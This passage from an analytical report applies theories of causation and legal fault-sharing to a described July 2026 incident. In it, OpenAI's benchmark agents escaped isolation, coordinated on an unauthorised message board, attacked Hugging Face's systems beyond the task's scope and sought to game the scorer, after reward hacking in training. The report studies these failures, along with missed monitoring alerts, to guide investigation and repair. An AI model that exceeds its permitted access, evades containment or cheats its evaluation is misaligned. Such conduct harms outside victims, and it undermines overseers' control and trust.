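Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects of two factors are additive, so that the difference between two models is the same for every prompt, it doesn't matter how common each prompt is. But he warned researchers against assuming additivity because their data show little interaction, since studies that cover a narrow range of conditions tend to underestimate interaction. *Conditional misalignment* supports his warning, because a study without the right cues would have found no interaction.

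### Shares of fault

Courts divide responsibility into percentages every day, but they usually divide fault, which depends on how people ought to have behaved, rather than causation. In the pharmacy case, the honest customer has a quarter of the causation by the Shapley value and probably none of the fault. The draw has another quarter, and nobody is at fault for it. A jury might still divide all of the fault between the developer and the pharmacy. If the customer had invented the doctor's approval, the Shapley values would be the same, but the customer would bear much of the fault.

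In *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, which Luo and colleagues discuss, the UK Supreme Court departed even further from causal shares. A claimant had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, so it would account for roughly 15% of the total risk. The court still assigned full responsibility to it because it had "materially increased the risk".

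The legal effect of a percentage also varies from place to place. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the main American rules with a $100,000 injury. A victim who is 1% at fault receives $99,000 under comparative negligence and nothing under contributory negligence. When there are several defendants, proportionate liability makes each pay only its own share, while joint and several liability lets the victim collect everything owed from any one of them. Under the latter rule, a defendant that is 1% at fault could have to pay the whole $99,000 if the others have no money.

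Some states use these rules only above a threshold, often 50% or 51%. A small difference in a jury's estimate can therefore decide whether a victim receives about half the loss or nothing, even though nobody can measure the number the jury is estimating. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* considers whether courts could instead apportion liability by comparing causes. It starts with the problem that "A was a more important cause of C than was B" has several meanings. The pharmacy example has the same problem, because the training is responsible for 4.5% or 90.5% of the added risk depending on which comparison the court uses.

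Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that holds AI developers and deployers responsible according to their relative fault. The rule applies when somebody sues under the state's antidiscrimination law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced, and it would not cover the pharmacy's dosing advice. Where it applies, a court has to compare how badly each company behaved, so evidence about what each knew and which precautions it skipped should matter more than a calculation of how much each contributed to the outcome.

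The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 protects the injured person from much of this dispute. It treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product and someone else's act or omission together cause an injury, the other party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If the pharmacy's model were legally defective, the developer would therefore not owe the customer less because the pharmacy had no dose check. The developer could still try to recover some of the money from the pharmacy under national law. The customer's own fault can reduce the payment, so the developer might owe less if the customer had lied about a doctor's approval.

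Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a developer and a deployer are separate companies, they can agree on the division by contract, either before any harm occurs or when they settle a claim. If their contract assigns 40% to the developer and 60% to the pharmacy, the numbers have a clear meaning, because the developer pays $40 of every $100 they owe an injured customer.

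## The criteria applied to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The pharmacy example was constructed so that all four conditions were necessary. After a real failure, investigators have to find out which conditions mattered, and much of the evidence belongs to a company that may be at fault. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is a good test of the criteria because OpenAI and outside researchers have both published long accounts of it.

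OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But some got online, found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

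Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

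Most of these agents could already produce the right flag, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would reject any flag not found in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so they gained nothing from the attack.

### The conditions under four heads

| Head | Condition | How well established |
|---|---|---|
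| Training | Rewards for getting around a task's limits | OpenAI says they "may have contributed" |
| Training | Training for persistence and teamwork | OpenAI says it contributed |
| Task and safeguards | Tasks that no model had ever solved | Strong association, no experiment |
| Task and safeguards | No filters for dangerous requests | Probably necessary |
| Task and safeguards | No production system prompt | Large effect in preliminary experiments |
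| Number of agents | Tens of thousands of agents, some running for days | METR says it contributed |
| Number of agents | A message board for sharing discoveries | Necessary for the attack as it unfolded |
| Environment and monitoring | A path to the internet | Necessary |
| Environment and monitoring | OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July | Necessary |
| Environment and monitoring | Missed warnings and too little monitoring | OpenAI says better monitoring would have given over a day's notice |

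The evidence that training contributed to the incident is inconclusive. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to what the model did in July. This caution is right because a rise during training doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the rewards.

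The evidence for unsolved tasks as a cause is stronger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to attack in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted flags that agents had found in other ways.

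To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. It had also left out the system prompt and surrounding software that its products use. In later experiments, adding the prompt and software cut the rate at which models attacked systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they may have tested other models, since it had stopped all use of the internal model by 25 July. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave a few attackers among tens of thousands of agents, so the result doesn't prove that including the prompt would have prevented the incident.

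Behaviour that is rare in any one agent becomes likely when enough agents are running. On 8 July at least two agents set up message boards, and the second didn't know about the first. If 20,000 agents were running, that is one in 10,000. At that rate, if agents act independently, a test with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of producing a message board and a test with 20,000 has about an 86% chance. The calculation applies only to the first message, because agents influenced one another once a board existed. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board before and during the attack, and over 90% of them joined in.

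OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared server that supplied software packages, and staff then found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood why the message board mattered. OpenAI now has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, and says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the responders had let the run continue after the alert in June.

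Two more necessary conditions lay outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face's software had undiscovered flaws, and some of its users' credentials were exposed on the internet.

### What each party put first

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models in a post on 21 July and published its full findings on 26 August, the same day as METR. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the joint investigation for Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

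Outside commentators had less evidence and different interests. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, recommended Hugging Face's detailed timeline to his readers while they waited for OpenAI's. Elastic, which sells security software, compared the attack with its own detection rules. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins criticised OpenAI's first announcement.

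| Party | What it put first | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An autonomous AI agent system | Telling users what had happened and which data was at risk |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Its models, running with reduced safeguards and "hyperfocused" on the test | Helping defenders understand what models can now do |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The internal model, and then its cheating on tasks | Explaining the behaviour and planning repairs |
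| METR | Communication between agents that should have been isolated | Explaining how the agents behaved and reasoned |
| Greenblatt for Redwood | A universal cheat and a joint effort to trick the scorer | Summarising the investigation for the public |
| Willison | An "accidental cyberattack" by OpenAI, with the escape still unexplained | Teaching readers about modern attacks |
| Elastic | A familiar series of steps through Hugging Face's systems | Showing what its products can detect |
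| Hutchins | OpenAI's conduct, especially its publicity | Judging OpenAI's response |

As in the dispute over Bhopal, much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Hugging Face named the agents because its own records showed little else. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Such records can show what an agent did to a server but not how OpenAI trained it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. The request for computing power is about the remedy and doesn't depend on which condition was the cause.

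OpenAI emphasizes different causes within a single document. The August post says that the internal model primarily drove the incident, that agents using a great deal of reasoning primarily drove it, and that looking up solutions online was "a primary driver". The technical report's chapter on security lists unexpected coordination, unknown software flaws and indirect routes through the network. Its chapter on alignment lists impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Both lists can be accurate, because one is for people who secure networks and the other is for people who train models.

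OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about the agents' main goal. OpenAI says they were mainly looking for solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, but the researchers had no time to check these results closely. The agents' goal affects which repair would work. Hiding the solutions would have little effect on agents that already had their flags, whereas an accurate description of the scorer might have led them to submit those flags and stop, which would still have been cheating but would not have involved attacking anyone.

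### Ranking the conditions

None of these parties ranked the conditions by the criteria that Mill and his successors proposed. This report does so below, using the published evidence.

Mill would refuse to rank the conditions or call any of them the primary driver. OpenAI comes close to his view when it attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it names only impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Mill would add the path to the internet, the decision to restart the tests and the flaws at Hugging Face.

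Under Mackie's theory, the ranking depends on the causal field. If engineers compare agents within the July tests, the missing safeguards are background, as in the AISI runs, because OpenAI had removed the same ones for every agent. The task ranks first because agents with unsolved tasks were far more likely to look for help. Contact with the message board ranks second, and training third, since at least two models took part. OpenAI's customers would compare the tests with the products they use, which puts the missing safeguards first and the test environment second. OpenAI invites this comparison by stressing that its products have protections that the tests lacked. That is true and relevant to customers, but it doesn't explain to Hugging Face why OpenAI's tests were unsafe.

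The ranking by statistical norms also depends on whether one compares agents or tests. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the message board, while 22% of tasks were unsolved and every agent ran without classifiers. Among agents, contact with the board therefore ranks first, the task second, training third and the environment last. Among tests, a message board is not unusual, because a test of that size would probably produce one. Missing classifiers are also common, since both OpenAI and AISI remove them for such tests. It is presumably much rarer for a company to restart a test two days after finding that someone has taken over one of its servers. Environment and monitoring therefore rank first among tests, followed by the training of an unusually persistent model, the number of agents and the task. Nobody has published comparable figures for other companies'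 tests, so this second ranking is only a judgment.

If the standard is the rules that applied to the test, training ranks first among the causes. METR found that the instructions clearly limited agents to one specified flaw, and that agents often recognised Hugging Face as out of bounds. The model malfunctioned in the same sense as the vending machine's lever, whether or not anyone can blame it. The environment ranks second because OpenAI designed it to keep agents off the internet and it didn't. The task is third because nobody intended the benchmark to contain impossible targets, and the number of agents is last because it broke no known rule.

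The missed warnings are harder to rank. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If it had no such rule in June, the responders who let the run continue may not have broken any rule. OpenAI also wrote most of the rules used in this ranking. Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests, and under a rule against exposing outsiders to that risk, the environment would rank first.

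How Hart and Honoré's criterion of a deliberate act applies here depends on whether a model's choice can count as one. No one at OpenAI intended the attack. Staff acted freely when they removed the safeguards and restarted the tests, but they didn't know what would follow. The agents knew more, and METR quotes one that acknowledged the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. These agents were weighing alternatives, so they resemble the revolver in a trap less than the pharmacy's chatbot did.

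If the agents' choices count as deliberate acts, their decision to attack ranks first, and the environment remains a cause because OpenAI had already seen agents exploit it. Training ranks next because it shaped the agents that made the decision, and the task and the number of agents come after it. If the agents' choices don't count, no condition is a deliberate act, and the ranking depends on what was abnormal.

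Two further difficulties are that the agents pressured one another and that there was no single decision to attack. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Fortune (2026) quoted someone pressing OpenAI for details who asked whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking, but METR found several coordinators and no overall commander. The attack went ahead without the agent that refused, so most individual decisions to join would probably fail the but-for test, even though the attack needed some agents to join.

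According to the August post, the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the lack of human direction as a defence.

The environment comes first under the control criterion, because OpenAI could close the path to the internet within hours and protect outsiders from every model and task. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut off the test environment's outbound access. Training comes second, since changing it takes longer but might protect against other ways out. The task and its safeguards come third, and the number of agents comes last, because even a small test can go wrong.

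OpenAI's earlier repair shows the limits of fixing a single flaw. After the July server failure, staff found a flaw, blocked it and rebuilt the server, much as Rasmussen's stop rule predicts. The new server came online early on 6 July, and less than 48 hours later agents were using it to reach the internet by another route. The repair had stopped them from using the first flaw, but they were still looking for a way out.

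### What the model would have done without the rewards

The environment's rank as a cause varies least across the criteria. It ranks first by control and by frequency among tests, and second by the rules of the test and by the comparison customers would make. It counts as a background condition mainly when the comparison is among agents that all shared it.

The case for training as the cause is weaker because nobody has shown that the rewards were necessary. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the internal model's particular training wasn't necessary for an agent to take part. The comparison is only partial, because these agents joined a message board that the internal model's agents had built, and OpenAI found that several of its models had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels during training. The reports also don't say how many agents ran each model,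 so readers can't compare how often each one misbehaved.

Researchers could test this better by training two copies of the internal model, one with rewards for getting around a task's limits and one without, and running each many times on the same tasks inside a sealed imitation of the internet. If both copies attacked outside systems equally often, the rewards would no longer be a plausible cause, although training for persistence might be. If only the rewarded copy attacked, the case for ranking training first under these criteria would be much stronger.

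The joint investigation could not determine whether training caused the behaviour. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had blocked access to the internal model, even for its own researchers. METR has separately called for root cause investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

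### Does recording every factor avoid the choice?

Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for such investigations in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in. It divides causes into three groups. System factors are lasting features of an agent, such as its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use and include the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. In this framework, system factors make an agent prone to failure, contextual factors trigger the failure, and cognitive errors lead most directly to the harm.

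In the July incident, the training rewards and the thin system prompt are system factors. The unsolved tasks, the faulty package server and the messages from other agents are contextual factors. The agents made a cognitive error when they misunderstood the scorer, and arguably another when they decided to continue an attack they knew was out of scope. This record is more useful than "model error", and it includes the false belief about the scorer, which is easy to miss when looking for someone to blame.

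The framework has no obvious place for two important conditions. It describes how one agent fails, so it doesn't easily capture the effect of running tens of thousands of agents together. Its three groups also don't cover the decision to let a run continue after an alert. Investigators could borrow from an aviation scheme, described by Ezell and colleagues, that has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences.

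Recording many factors delays part of the selection of a cause, and the delay can be valuable. Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but those who handled the server failure a week later did not recognize the board's importance. A shared list of factors might have stopped them from treating the incident as an ordinary software flaw.

Investigators still make some selections while listing the factors. As with the pharmacy, they can't list every necessary condition, and some factors fit more than one group. Ezell and colleagues advise them to use "whichever category most helps identify appropriate interventions", so an investigator's idea of the remedy affects the record from the start. In their example, a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour can count as a system factor if the developer should redesign the reward, or as a contextual factor if the developer should explain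 the task better.

A company also selects among causes when it decides what to change. OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so the company didn't need to name a single cause. But the plan in the technical report has no item for finding impossible tasks in other tests or for limiting how many agents run at once, even though OpenAI lists impossible tasks first among the events behind the agents' behaviour. OpenAI may have good reasons for choosing other remedies, since it values agents that persist with hard problems and can't always tell in advance which problems are impossible. Those reasons don't make the impossible tasks any less a cause of the attack.
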